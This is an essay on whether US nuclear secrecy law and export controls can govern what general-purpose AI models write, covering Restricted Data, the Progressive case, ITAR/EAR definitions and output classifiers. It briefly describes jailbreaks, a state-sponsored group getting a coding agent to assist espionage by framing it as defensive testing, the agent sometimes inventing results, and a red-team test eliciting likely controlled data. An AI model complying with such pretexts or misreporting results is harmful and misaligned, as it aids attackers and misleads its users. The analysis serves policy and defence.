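# Content-based restrictions on the outputs of general-purpose AI models in high-consequence domains

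## What it means to restrict technical content, and why AI models make it harder

A content-based restriction on technical information is a rule that forbids people from sharing certain knowledge because of what a recipient could do with it. The United States has had such rules since the 1940s. The Atomic Energy Act covers information about nuclear weapons, which it calls Restricted Data, and two sets of export regulations cover the know-how behind missiles, radar and many other goods. Each has its own name for the information it covers, and "controlled technical information" is a convenient term for all of it.

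Lawmakers wrote these rules with documents, shipments and conversations between people in mind. A general-purpose AI model, by contrast, composes a new explanation for whoever asks, on almost any subject. Whether the old rules can govern such models matters most in high-consequence domains, where misused technical help could cause mass harm. These domains are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and serious cyberattacks.

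### Chips, weights and outputs

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, unlike a narrow program that only plays chess, for example. Developers train such a model on examples rather than writing out its knowledge by hand. They build a network of simple processing units and feed it billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units when the network makes mistakes. These connection strengths are numbers called weights, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes as essentially the model's "knowledge". A model is harder to censor because its weights contain no list of prepared answers that a reviewer could go through and delete.

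Training on this scale takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The developer also needs chips every time somebody uses the model. The user enters a request, called a prompt, and the chips carry out the calculation that the weights define to produce text, code or some other response, called the output. Most people use models through a larger product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A product of this kind can include a filter that stops harmful prompts or answers.

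A government can control chips, weights and outputs separately. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that extends controls to foreign data centres supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. A January 2025 rule placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private), but the next administration abandoned it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). The November 2026 rule then removed the category from the regulations, according to the law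 firm Morrison Foerster's client briefing, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In June 2026, the Commerce Department also ordered one developer to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to two of its running models.

*AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, argues that debates over chips and weights have drawn attention away from model outputs. Someone who obtains the weights can run the model without its restrictions, modify it, or study it to build a competitor. But someone who wants help with a missile guidance system doesn't need the weights if the model will provide it through an ordinary account on a public website. A filter on outputs works only while the developer, or another company willing to run the filter, operates the model. Some developers publish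 their weights for anyone to download, and Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model after release and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

Regulators can describe chips and weights with numbers, which is a large advantage. Export control lists identify goods by technical specification, as SIPRI explains. The November 2026 rule applies once a data centre supplies the companies in question with more than 12 million units of a standard measure of processing performance, and the abandoned rule on weights covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. No such figure separates a dangerous paragraph from a harmless one, so someone has to read the text or build a machine that can.

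### Why developers and governments now care

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. In August 2026 one of those developers, Anthropic, reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Its assessments showed that the model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", by which the company means capabilities that the actor could not find anywhere else. The government has similar worries. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies its chip rule by listing threats that include more effective weapons of mass destruction and coordinated cyber-espionage.

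The suspicion that AI laboratories use warnings to sell their products is reasonable in general, but it fits Fable 5 rather badly. Companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some of the laboratories' warnings belong under "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", the old name for a sales technique. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, even though it expects AI to do the most good in biology and knew the block would frustrate legitimate users. A more serious doubt is how much information can achieve by itself. A would-be attacker with excellent instructions still has to obtain materials and make them work, and Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to assess how far these barriers still hold people back.

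In cybersecurity the barrier is lower, because a model's output can itself be the weapon. A person can run the code a model writes straight away, and a model connected to software tools can run it too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. The group got the agent to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the group delegated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to the agent, including finding weaknesses, harvesting passwords and sorting the stolen data. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and the group had to check the results by hand because the agent sometimes invented them.

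That disguise worked because defenders and attackers do much the same things. Knowledge or tools with both legitimate and harmful uses are called dual-use, and much of biology is dual-use too. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a common blood pressure medicine. Scientists developed it by isolating the components of a snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A rule against helping anyone isolate toxins would have applied to their work.

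### A blueprint and an answer

The oldest feature of content restrictions is that they depend on what the information enables, regardless of who produced it. At first, this seems to make them easier to apply to AI. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting military goods and knowledge, define technical data as information "required for the design, development, production, manufacture, assembly, operation, repair" and similar work on defence articles. The definition includes blueprints, drawings, photographs, plans, instructions and documentation, and doesn't mention who or what produced them (*§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations). According to Just Security, it applies equally whether a human engineer produced the information, somebody photocopied it from a blueprint, or an AI model synthesised it. Nuclear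 law is similar. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that the nuclear category of Restricted Data includes information that is neither government data nor the product of government research.

A working schematic of a guidance system carries the same risk whether it appears in a chat window or a leaked file. People can therefore decide whether an answer is restricted without first settling whether the model is an author or understands what it writes.

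One reason AI models make technical content harder to restrict is how the information is created. A blueprint for a radar component, by contrast, exists before anyone asks for it. An export lawyer and an engineer can spend several hours comparing it with the regulations and stamp it with the result, which then applies to every copy. When a customer abroad requests the drawing, the firm decides based on the stamp and who the customer is.

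An AI model composes each answer on request, for one reader. The next person words the question differently and gets a different text, so reviewing the first answer reveals little about the second. The reader can also report a problem, such as a failed step, and get a correction fitted to their equipment. Just Security compares this to having a technical consultant on demand. The answer may also combine facts from many public sources in a way that nobody had written down before. Bengio and colleagues call settings like this open-ended domains, in which developers typically cannot anticipate and test every possible way a system might be used.

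An engineer answering questions by telephone is arguably a closer comparison to an AI model than a blueprint is, because the engineer also composes answers on the spot. Export rules apply to what the engineer tells a foreign caller just as they apply to drawings, so the law can deal with improvised speech. But it relies on the engineer's judgement. The engineer has had some training in the rules, has some idea who is calling, can check with the legal department before answering, and may face penalties for getting it wrong. A public model answers enormous numbers of strangers within seconds, so someone has to supply that judgement by other means.

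### What a working restriction needs

Four things have to be in place before a restriction on content can do its job:

1. a definition of what the law restricts;
2. a way to recognise restricted content when it appears;
3. knowledge of who receives it;
4. someone who answers for failures.

The firm with the radar drawing can manage all four with a lawyer, a stamp and a customer list. All four are in doubt for AI models, and the following sections examine them in turn.

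A definition of restricted content has to be more exact for a model than for documents. A vague phrase in a regulation can work when a specialist applies it to one drawing at a time and can ask the agency about a hard case. With a model, the same phrase has to be used to classify millions of answers that nobody has seen yet, and some of them, such as an explanation of how to harden steel, apply to both gun barrels and kitchen knives.

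Recognizing restricted content is mostly a technical matter. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from the AI governance research group GovAI, lists both among current practices, along with monitoring, access control and pre-release testing. Classifiers do much of the monitoring. A classifier is an automated system, often a smaller AI model, that scores a prompt or an answer for restricted content and triggers an action when the score is high enough.

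Suppose a school gives pupils an AI homework helper and forbids it to reveal the answers to Friday's history test. A classifier scores every question and reply for how likely it is to give the answers away. One pupil asks for a good book on the period the test covers, and the classifier blocks the request. This is a false positive, permitted content that the classifier flags. Another pupil happens to ask a test question in different words, the classifier doesn't flag it, and the helper answers. This is a false negative, restricted content that gets through. A third pupil discovers that the helper will write a short play in which a teacher reads the answer sheet aloud. This is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should block.

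The school has an easier time than a biology company would, because the teacher has a list of the answers on Friday's test. Dual-use fields have no such list, and a stricter setting that stops more dangerous requests will usually stop more innocent ones too. For example, Anthropic's early safeguards for Fable 5 caught people who only wanted help understanding their lab results.

A developer that has checked who its users are can rely less on the classifier, because a request that looks alarming from an anonymous account may be routine from a vaccine laboratory. Applying the export rules can also require knowing the recipient's nationality and location, since these can determine whether a transfer needs a licence. Users of a public website can misstate both, and those who intend harm have the most reason to do so.

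It is also unclear who is responsible when a restriction fails. When an engineer emails a restricted drawing abroad, the engineer or the employer is responsible. When a model produces equivalent content, the user typed the request, the developer trained the model, and another company may run the product that delivered the answer. None of them wrote the text, and perhaps only the user, who wanted it, has read it. This matters because classifiers cost money and irritate customers, so a company that isn't responsible for what gets through has little commercial reason to pay for a good one.

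## How US nuclear law defines forbidden information

Nuclear law restricts a broader range of information than any other US law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 controlled information about a whole subject, and the 1954 Act that replaced it kept most of that control. Quist (2002), in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, describes the two Acts as the only US statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. Most other official secrets are protected under executive orders, which a president can rewrite.

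### Restricted Data, part by part

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* define Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of these subjects:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material, which chiefly means plutonium and uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235;
3. the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

Data drops out of the category when the government declassifies it or moves it to another category.

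Some of these words have their own definitions, which widen the category. "Atomic weapon" includes prototypes and test devices, but excludes a missile or aircraft that can be separated from the bomb. "Design" covers drawings, the information in them and the research data behind that information. Research includes theoretical analysis, so a page of equations can be Restricted Data even if nobody has built anything. The word "concerning" sets no minimum level of detail or danger, so the third part of the definition, read alone, would cover a school textbook's account of a nuclear power station.

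Congress first considered a narrower bill, introduced by Senator Brien McMahon in December 1945, that would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Quist reports that legislators had difficulty separating the two. One witness told a Senate committee that basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". The final Act controlled both.

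### Born secret

Most government secrets are ordinary information until an official decides to classify them, but information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is classified from the moment it comes into being. This doctrine is known as "born secret" or "born classified". Quist explains that a new discovery was thought to be potentially so important to national security that it needed immediate control.

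This was less strange in 1946 than it sounds now. The government owned almost all the fissionable material in the country and controlled everything from uranium mining to reactor fuel, so nearly all new atomic information came from secret projects. But the Act also covers what private people work out for themselves. They may legally derive a weapon design, but may not give it to anyone who lacks authority to receive it. Quist points out that they might not even be allowed to keep it.

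For decades the government enforced this mostly by request. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body then in charge, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies complied when the Commission asked them to stop private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges.

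The Department of Energy, which now runs the system, has softened the doctrine in its regulations. The eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* allows new information to be classified as Restricted Data (RD) only if it fits the definition and its unauthorised release is reasonably likely to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The Department's director of classification considers, among other things, how widely known the information is, whether it would help an adversary or a terrorist, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. The director can't classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so.

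Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide to classify privately generated information. The decision must be in writing, and the Department must then announce it publicly but need not give details. Quist dates the first such decision to June 2001, when the Secretary classified some private information about a laser method of separating isotopes.

It is unclear whether private information is restricted before anyone makes that decision. The statute's wording suggests it is, while the regulation suggests a senior official has to classify it first. If a company were prosecuted for disclosing such information, it would presumably rely on the regulation, and the prosecutor would rely on the statute.

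### How information leaves the category

The definition covers whole subjects, so officials make many of the finer distinctions by declassifying specific information. The U.S. Code's *Control of Information* requires them to release whatever they can publish "without undue risk" and to keep reviewing the rest. Quist notes that the 1946 Act set a stricter test, allowing release only if publication would not adversely affect national security. Congress relaxed the test in 1954, when American companies needed reactor information to build a civilian power industry.

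Declassification applies to information, wherever it appears, as well as to particular documents. Officials record their decisions topic by topic in classification guides, and the eCFR gives starting presumptions for broad areas:

| Area | Presumed open | Presumed Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Generic effects of nuclear weapons | Detailed designs and functional descriptions, including those of retired weapons |
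| Materials | Properties of uranium and plutonium at standard temperature and pressure | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, where they are mainly useful for weapons work |
| Production | General descriptions and theory of operation | Details of critical steps or components |
| Reactors | Civilian power reactors | Features of military reactors that civilian ones don't share or require |

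In the production row, the two columns cover the same subject and differ only in level of detail. A lawyer reviewing a finished document can see how detailed it is, but a conversation with an AI model can start in the open column and gradually move into the other as follow-up questions lead to more detailed answers.

Under the eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, an unauthorised release does not automatically declassify information, although officials will consider declassifying it if the leak is authoritative or credible enough. A public website can therefore contain Restricted Data, and a developer can collect it along with other material when assembling training data.

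### Crimes and injunctions

The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* makes it a crime for a member of the public to pass on Restricted Data only if the person intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, or has "reason to believe" the data will be used to do so. Someone with that intent can be imprisoned for life, while someone who only has reason to believe faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. Under the neighbouring provision, acquiring Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends the injury or advantage.

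The rule for insiders is stricter. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* covers present and former government employees, contractors and licensees. They commit an offence if they knowingly pass data to an unauthorised person and have reason to believe it is Restricted Data, even if they expect no harm.

Under the *Injunction proceedings* section of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to engage" in a violation. The government used this power against a magazine in 1979.

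### United States v. Progressive

In February 1979 a freelance writer named Howard Morland finished an article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?*, he had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees. Morland thought ordinary citizens needed the information to form opinions about nuclear weapons. The magazine's managing editor sent the Department a copy and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy.

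Department officials answered that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. They told the editors that publication would help other nations develop hydrogen bombs, and offered to help rewrite that part. The magazine decided to publish anyway. The government sued on March 8, and the next day Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, then considered whether to extend the block until the case was decided.

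The magazine argued that the information was already public. The government replied that some of it wasn't, and that facts from public sources could become dangerous when an author combined them. Hans Bethe, whose own article the Commission had cut in 1950, supported the government with a sworn statement that the manuscript's design concepts did not appear in the public literature. Warren read the evidence and agreed that the article contained concepts, vital to the bomb's operation, that he could not find in public sources.

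Warren also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to work out which facts mattered and which questions to ask. He gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which few of its readers could have done.

The judge thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of chain reactions, and that nobody spotted the mistake for about a year. He did not think the article was a set of instructions. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, since it takes heavy industry and a team of skilled scientists.

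Warren held that publishing in a magazine counts as communicating under the statute, that the statute was not too vague as applied to this article, and that the defendants had reason to believe publication would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. He acknowledged that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, but wrote that wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He concluded that the case fell within a narrow exception to the First Amendment's rule against blocking publication in advance. He proposed that a panel of five mediators settle which passages to cut, and issued the injunction when the parties didn't agree to this.

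No higher court reviewed his reasoning. Quist reports that the government dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's entry for *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated October 1, lists the case as "dismissed" and includes no opinion. According to Parker's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* (2009), *The Progressive* published the article that November.

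Parker thinks that the opinion provides precedent for later decisions about classification. Lawyers will certainly cite it, since Quist knew of no other lawsuit against a private party who refused to keep Restricted Data quiet. But Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that it does not bind other courts. The opinion also left two questions open. Warren found that some of Morland's concepts were not public, so he did not have to rule on an article made up entirely of public facts. Nobody stood trial, so no jury considered how much a person must know to have "reason to believe".

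### Part 810 and public information

Part 810 of the Department of Energy's regulations separately controls American help for foreign nuclear programmes. The Atomic Energy Act forbids people under US jurisdiction to take part in producing special nuclear material abroad, even indirectly, unless the Secretary of Energy authorises it. Part 810 explains when that authorisation is available. It covers technical data, such as blueprints and manuals, and assistance, such as training and consulting. Some transfers already have a general authorisation, and for others a company has to apply for a specific one.

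Part 810 restricts public information much less than the law on Restricted Data does. It exempts information generally accessible to the public without restriction, along with the results of fundamental research. An engineer can send a published textbook on reactors to any country without asking the Department of Energy.

This exemption would cover much of what an AI model says about nuclear power, such as a summary of a published textbook. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a model helping a foreign plant adapt published methods to its own equipment. The facts may all be public, but the plant is getting the kind of help it would otherwise buy from a consultant, and Part 810 counts consulting as assistance. A regulator could reasonably argue that the exemption covers the facts but not help in applying them.

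### Weapon designs from open sources

People were deriving weapon concepts from published science before the Atomic Energy Act existed. After the discovery of nuclear fission, physicists in the United States began to withhold some of their papers at the urging of Leo Szilard. It was hard to know which papers to withhold. In 1940 Berkeley scientists published a report on a new element, neptunium, that contained a clue to the use of plutonium in weapons, and the British embassy protested. Withholding papers also revealed information. Quist describes a Russian expert who noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

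The Nth Country Experiment was a government test in the 1960s of whether physicists could design a nuclear bomb from the open literature. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California gave the task to a few young physicists with doctorates but no background in weapons, and it judged their design credible.

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who called himself a below-average physics student, designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information. He wanted to show that plutonium needed stronger safeguards, arguing that if a student could produce a design, almost any intelligent person could. Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

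A design on paper is far from a weapon, and neither Phillips nor the Livermore physicists built one. But these cases suggest that secrecy about basic concepts is weak protection once the underlying science is public. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) propose the Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. They point out that no non-state group has been widely reported to possess a nuclear weapon, although they allow that the success of "born secret" may be indirect. They also note that atomic weapons required infrastructure as well as discovery. Because the necessary materials and factories have always been hard to obtain, it is difficult to tell how much secrecy has helped keep nuclear weapons from such groups.

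### Can a model's answer be Restricted Data?

The definition of Restricted Data covers data about weapon design no matter who produced it, and *Progressive* suggests that taking the information from public sources is no defence. Zhang and Henderson therefore conclude that a model may well communicate Restricted Data if it assembles such sources into instructions for a nuclear bomb.

This argument is convincing where it relies on the definition, but its reliance on *Progressive* is weaker for a model that only combines public facts, because Warren did not have to decide that question. It is stronger if the model works out something its sources don't contain, because the answer would then include concepts missing from the public literature, as Warren found Morland's article did. More capable models are therefore more likely to produce answers that the Act covers.

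Even if an answer is Restricted Data, the government still has to show that somebody broke the law by communicating it. The U.S. Code defines a "person" as an individual, company, institution, government or similar body, a list that doesn't include software, although Zhang and Henderson write as though the model itself might be liable.

The user is also a poor candidate. Someone who asks a question and reads the answer has received information, which is a crime only if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A user who forwards the answer to others does communicate it, but only after the model has provided it.

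The company that runs the model sends the answer from its own computers to a customer, which looks like communication in the ordinary sense. But usually no one at the company has read the answer before the customer does, whereas the editors of *The Progressive* had read Morland's article and chosen to print it. The U.S. Code applies to people who have "possession of, access to, control over" the information. It is odd to say that a company possesses an answer its model has not yet written, although its computers do hold the text once the model has written it.

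Zhang and Henderson suggest that if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from a model's published weights, the weights themselves may be born secret. Publishing them would then be the communication, even before any user asked a question. For a closed model, whose developer can filter its answers, only the answers might be born secret. This distinction is difficult to apply because retrieval is a matter of degree. A user with more expertise and patience may be able to get a working concept from a model when another user gets nothing.

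#### Reason to believe

An ordinary developer does not intend to injure the United States, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that the developer had reason to believe the data would be used to injure it. Zhang and Henderson think this may be easy to show. On their reading, Warren more or less assumed that the editors had reason to believe this once the government had shown that the information was dangerous. They add that developers have publicly warned of nuclear risks from their own models. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it believed the industry was "substantially closer" to such risks than a year earlier.

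But *The Progressive* had much more specific notice. Department of Energy officials had read the article and told the editors, by telephone and then in person, that publishing it would help foreign nations. A developer's general warning about future models doesn't identify any particular answer, or any user who intends to misuse it. The statute also requires reason to believe that the data "will be" used to cause injury or secure an advantage, which is stronger than reason to believe that it might be.

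Treating safety warnings as evidence of guilt would also be perverse, because the developer that tested its model most carefully and published the results would be the easiest to prosecute, while one that never tested could plead ignorance. But if the Department told a developer that its model was giving out Restricted Data on a certain topic, and the developer did nothing, the case would be much closer to *The Progressive*'s.

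The U.S. Code's stricter disclosure rule for insiders might also apply to an AI developer that sells its models to a federal agency, since on a literal reading the developer is a contractor of that agency. A prosecutor would then not have to show that the developer expected any harm, but would still have to show that it communicated the data knowingly. Congress was probably thinking of people who learned secrets through official work, and a court might well refuse to extend the rule to a company whose model derived them independently.

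An injunction avoids some of these problems, because the government can ask for one before anyone commits a crime. But Warren's order concerned a single manuscript, and officials could point to the passages they wanted removed. A court order against a model would have to cover answers that don't exist yet, so the developer would need a way to tell which ones the order forbade.

#### Recognising a secret without a clearance

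People without a security clearance can read the statutory definition and the Department's presumptions, and can tell from them that a general account of fission is allowed and a detailed weapon design is not. Officials draw the line between the two in classification guides. Guides that contain Restricted Data are themselves classified, so a developer without a clearance can't use them to train a filter.

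A developer can't just ask an expert either. Under the eCFR, a person with access to Restricted Data must not confirm whether something in the open literature is classified or technically accurate, since an adversary could learn from the confirmation which of many published claims to believe. A developer who shows a retired weapons scientist a worrying answer from its model may therefore get no useful reply. The Department can respond, as it did to *The Progressive*, but a response about a particular answer reveals something about which information is classified.

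Even people with clearances may misjudge whether material is Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) removed a provision under which people sent material for review when they believed it might be Restricted Data, because such beliefs "may be unreliable". Specially trained reviewers must now check anything that potentially contains it. Experts also disagreed in 1979, when their sworn statements left Warren with "diametrically opposite opinions". The Department designed its system for a small number of organisations, and the 2018 rule describes the number of private entities with access to Restricted Data as very small.

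A developer without access to classified information can try to avoid releasing it by blocking anything that resembles weapon design, but its model will then refuse some students, historians and arms-control researchers. To block more selectively, the developer needs help from people who know which information is classified. This is why Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear weapons stockpile.

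## How export controls apply to what a model writes

US export controls cover far more subjects than nuclear secrecy does, but a developer can read their lists without a security clearance. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which apply to military items on the US Munitions List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply mainly to dual-use items on the Commerce Control List, from machine tools to toxins. Both agencies also control information about the listed items.

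### Technical data, technology and the word "required"

The ITAR defines technical data as the information required to make or use defence articles. The definition in the eCFR's *Technical data* excludes scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, general descriptions of military systems, and basic marketing information. An AI model can therefore explain how radar measures distance, or what a fighter jet uses its radar for, without producing technical data.

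The EAR's equivalent term is "technology". BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines it as information, in any form including speech, that is necessary for developing, producing, using or repairing an item. The EAR generally control only "required" technology, the part "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance level that puts an item on the list.

In an example from BIS, a product is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or above. A manufacturer can reach at most 399 MHz with production technologies A, B and C, and can reach 400 MHz by adding D and E. Only D and E are "required", even though the manufacturer needs all five.

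A long answer about making this product could contain controlled technology only in two paragraphs on D and E. Someone who already has A, B and C could ask about D alone and get a short, ordinary-looking reply. A reviewer would have to understand what D does for the finished product to recognise the reply as controlled.

Many entries on the lists set numerical thresholds. One passage of the EAR, reproduced by the trade-regulation site CustomsMobile, covers certain microwave amplifier chips rated between 2.7 and 6.8 gigahertz if their peak power output exceeds 300 watts. But the threshold describes the chip, and advice on cooling an amplifier may help with both a 200-watt chip and a 350-watt one. Other entries have no threshold. For some military aircraft, BIS controls any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use", however minor.

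The ITAR also control defence services, which include helping foreign persons design, build, repair or use defence articles, according to the text of the regulations at Lexaris, an online collection of legislation. Supplying controlled technical data is a separate item in the same definition. On a strict reading, a company could therefore provide a defence service using only public facts, much as an engineer can provide assistance under the nuclear rules in Part 810. This reading would matter for AI models because they are often most useful when they apply well-known methods to a particular person's problem.

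### Exports that never leave the country

Sending a drawing abroad is an export, and so is telling a foreigner what it contains. CustomsMobile's *Release* reproduces the EAR provision, under which people release technology by letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals it, or through "oral or written exchanges" in the United States or abroad. The ITAR provision, also at CustomsMobile, has nearly the same wording. A chat with an AI model fits "written exchanges" fairly naturally, although a developer might object that an exchange must be between people.

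A deemed export is a release of controlled information to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. The eCFR's *Foreign person* excludes permanent residents, and BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts them too, along with citizens and certain people under legal protection. Under the eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, sending technical data from a person in the United States to a US person there is not an export.

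The two sets of regulations use different rules to decide which country a release to a foreign person counts as an export to. The EAR provision, in BIS's *Export*, counts only the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR provision, in CustomsMobile's *Export*, counts every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. If a Russian moved to Canada and became a Canadian citizen, a release to that person in New York would be an export to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and Russia under the ITAR.

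### Information that is already public

Both sets of regulations exempt public information, but the EAR's exemption is broader. Under the eCFR's *Published*, unclassified technology is outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread. Posting it on an open website, selling it through a subscription anyone can buy, or putting it in a public library is enough.

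The ITAR equivalent is the public domain, which Lexaris sets out as a list of channels. Bookshops, libraries, patents, unrestricted subscriptions and open conferences in the United States all qualify. Other public releases count only after the relevant government agency has approved them. A missile drawing posted on a website without permission is arguably not in the public domain, even though anyone can see it. A developer that trains a model on the open internet may therefore collect material that is exempt under the EAR but not under the ITAR.

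The EAR and ITAR also exempt fundamental research. The EAR exemption, set out in BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, applies only if the results are intended for publication. The ITAR exemption covers research at accredited American universities and colleges if the results are ordinarily published and shared. An AI company's confidential tests would not normally qualify under either.

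Publishing something doesn't always remove it from control under the EAR. A file for making a gun stays subject to the EAR after it is posted online if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. BIS separated an explanation of how something works from a file that a machine can execute, and it could conceivably do the same for some of the code that AI models write.

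### Does the law already cover outputs?

Export controls define the information they cover without regard to who or what wrote it, so some of what AI models write very probably fits the definitions. The main dispute is whether the exemptions for public information apply to it.

Just Security argues that the export-control exemptions for public information often don't cover a model's answers. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, or infer something its sources don't contain. Each answer also goes to only one user, so it isn't available to the public as the exemptions require, even if the model runs on a public website.

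A model may rarely produce controlled information, because most of its answers restate public material. Just Security accepts that many answers will qualify for the exemptions, and ordinary questions about science and engineering rarely come close to anything on the control lists. But that rarity doesn't help a developer whose model has just sent controlled information to a foreign user.

A harder case is an answer that assembles ten facts from ten open websites into a working design procedure. Just Security would say that the procedure wasn't public, even though the developer could reply that every fact in it was. The regulations don't clearly settle this, and Judge Warren didn't have to settle it for nuclear information in the *Progressive* case either. Just Security's position seems strongest when the answer contains a value or a step that is in none of the sources. It is weaker when the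 model has only put public facts in a helpful order, since much ordinary teaching does the same.

A developer could also argue that a chatbot's answers are published under the exemption for subscriptions, since anyone can buy a subscription. But unlike magazine subscribers, who all receive the same article, chatbot subscribers buy the chance to ask questions. One customer cannot look up another's answer, and may get a different one to the same question.

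Under the EAR, a private answer to one foreign engineer might need a licence, but the publication argument suggests that the developer could remove most such answers from control by posting them on an open website, where many more foreign engineers could read them. The ITAR avoid this result by requiring government approval for that kind of release. The EAR's approach made some sense when publishing took effort and authors usually had reasons to keep valuable know-how private, but it is a poor fit for a company that could publish millions of answers automatically.

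Developers can fairly complain that nobody has told them which view is right. According to Just Security, neither DDTC nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance on outputs as of late 2025. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order restricted foreign access to two models rather than restricting particular answers. The lack of guidance does not change what the definitions cover, but it leaves each company to decide how much risk to take, so a cautious company may block a lot of harmless engineering while a competitor that accepts more risk blocks very little.

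### The Law Reform Institute's test

The Law Reform Institute, the US legal group whose staff wrote the Just Security article, tested whether models can produce controlled information. It worked with an ITAR expert who used to analyse for DDTC whether items belonged on the Munitions List. They questioned publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of defence articles. Every model gave at least one answer that would likely qualify as technical data.

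The testers asked only straightforward questions and used no jailbreaks, which makes the result more worrying because a determined user would probably get more. They also tested models from 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones, although safeguards have changed too.

The test doesn't show how often models produce controlled information, and the institute presents it as a proof of concept. The word "likely" also reflects an expert's opinion, and only the government can make an official determination. The institute has sensibly kept the categories secret so that its findings don't become a guide to evading the rules, but this prevents others from repeating the test.

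A more serious limitation is that nobody built anything to check whether the answers were correct. Accuracy affects the legal question as well as the danger. If a model describes a component that would never work, it is hard to see how the description is "required" for making it. But an answer with one wrong dimension could still contain most of a controlled design, and a competent engineer would correct the dimension. An expert reading the text can judge whether it looks like technical data, but may not be able to tell these two cases apart without building the component.

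### Who is the exporter?

Export rules make the exporter responsible for getting a licence. BIS defines the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item abroad, acting for one of the parties that mainly benefit from the transaction. These parties are usually the seller and the buyer. The ITAR don't define "exporter", but Just Security interprets them as implying much the same definition.

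The developer is the most plausible exporter when it also runs the model, because it decides who can have an account, which safeguards to install and whether to offer the service abroad, and it earns the subscription fee. Just Security reaches this conclusion for closed models run by their developers. The answer is less clear if another American firm builds a product on the model, sets its instructions and signs up the customers, because both companies then control part of the transaction.

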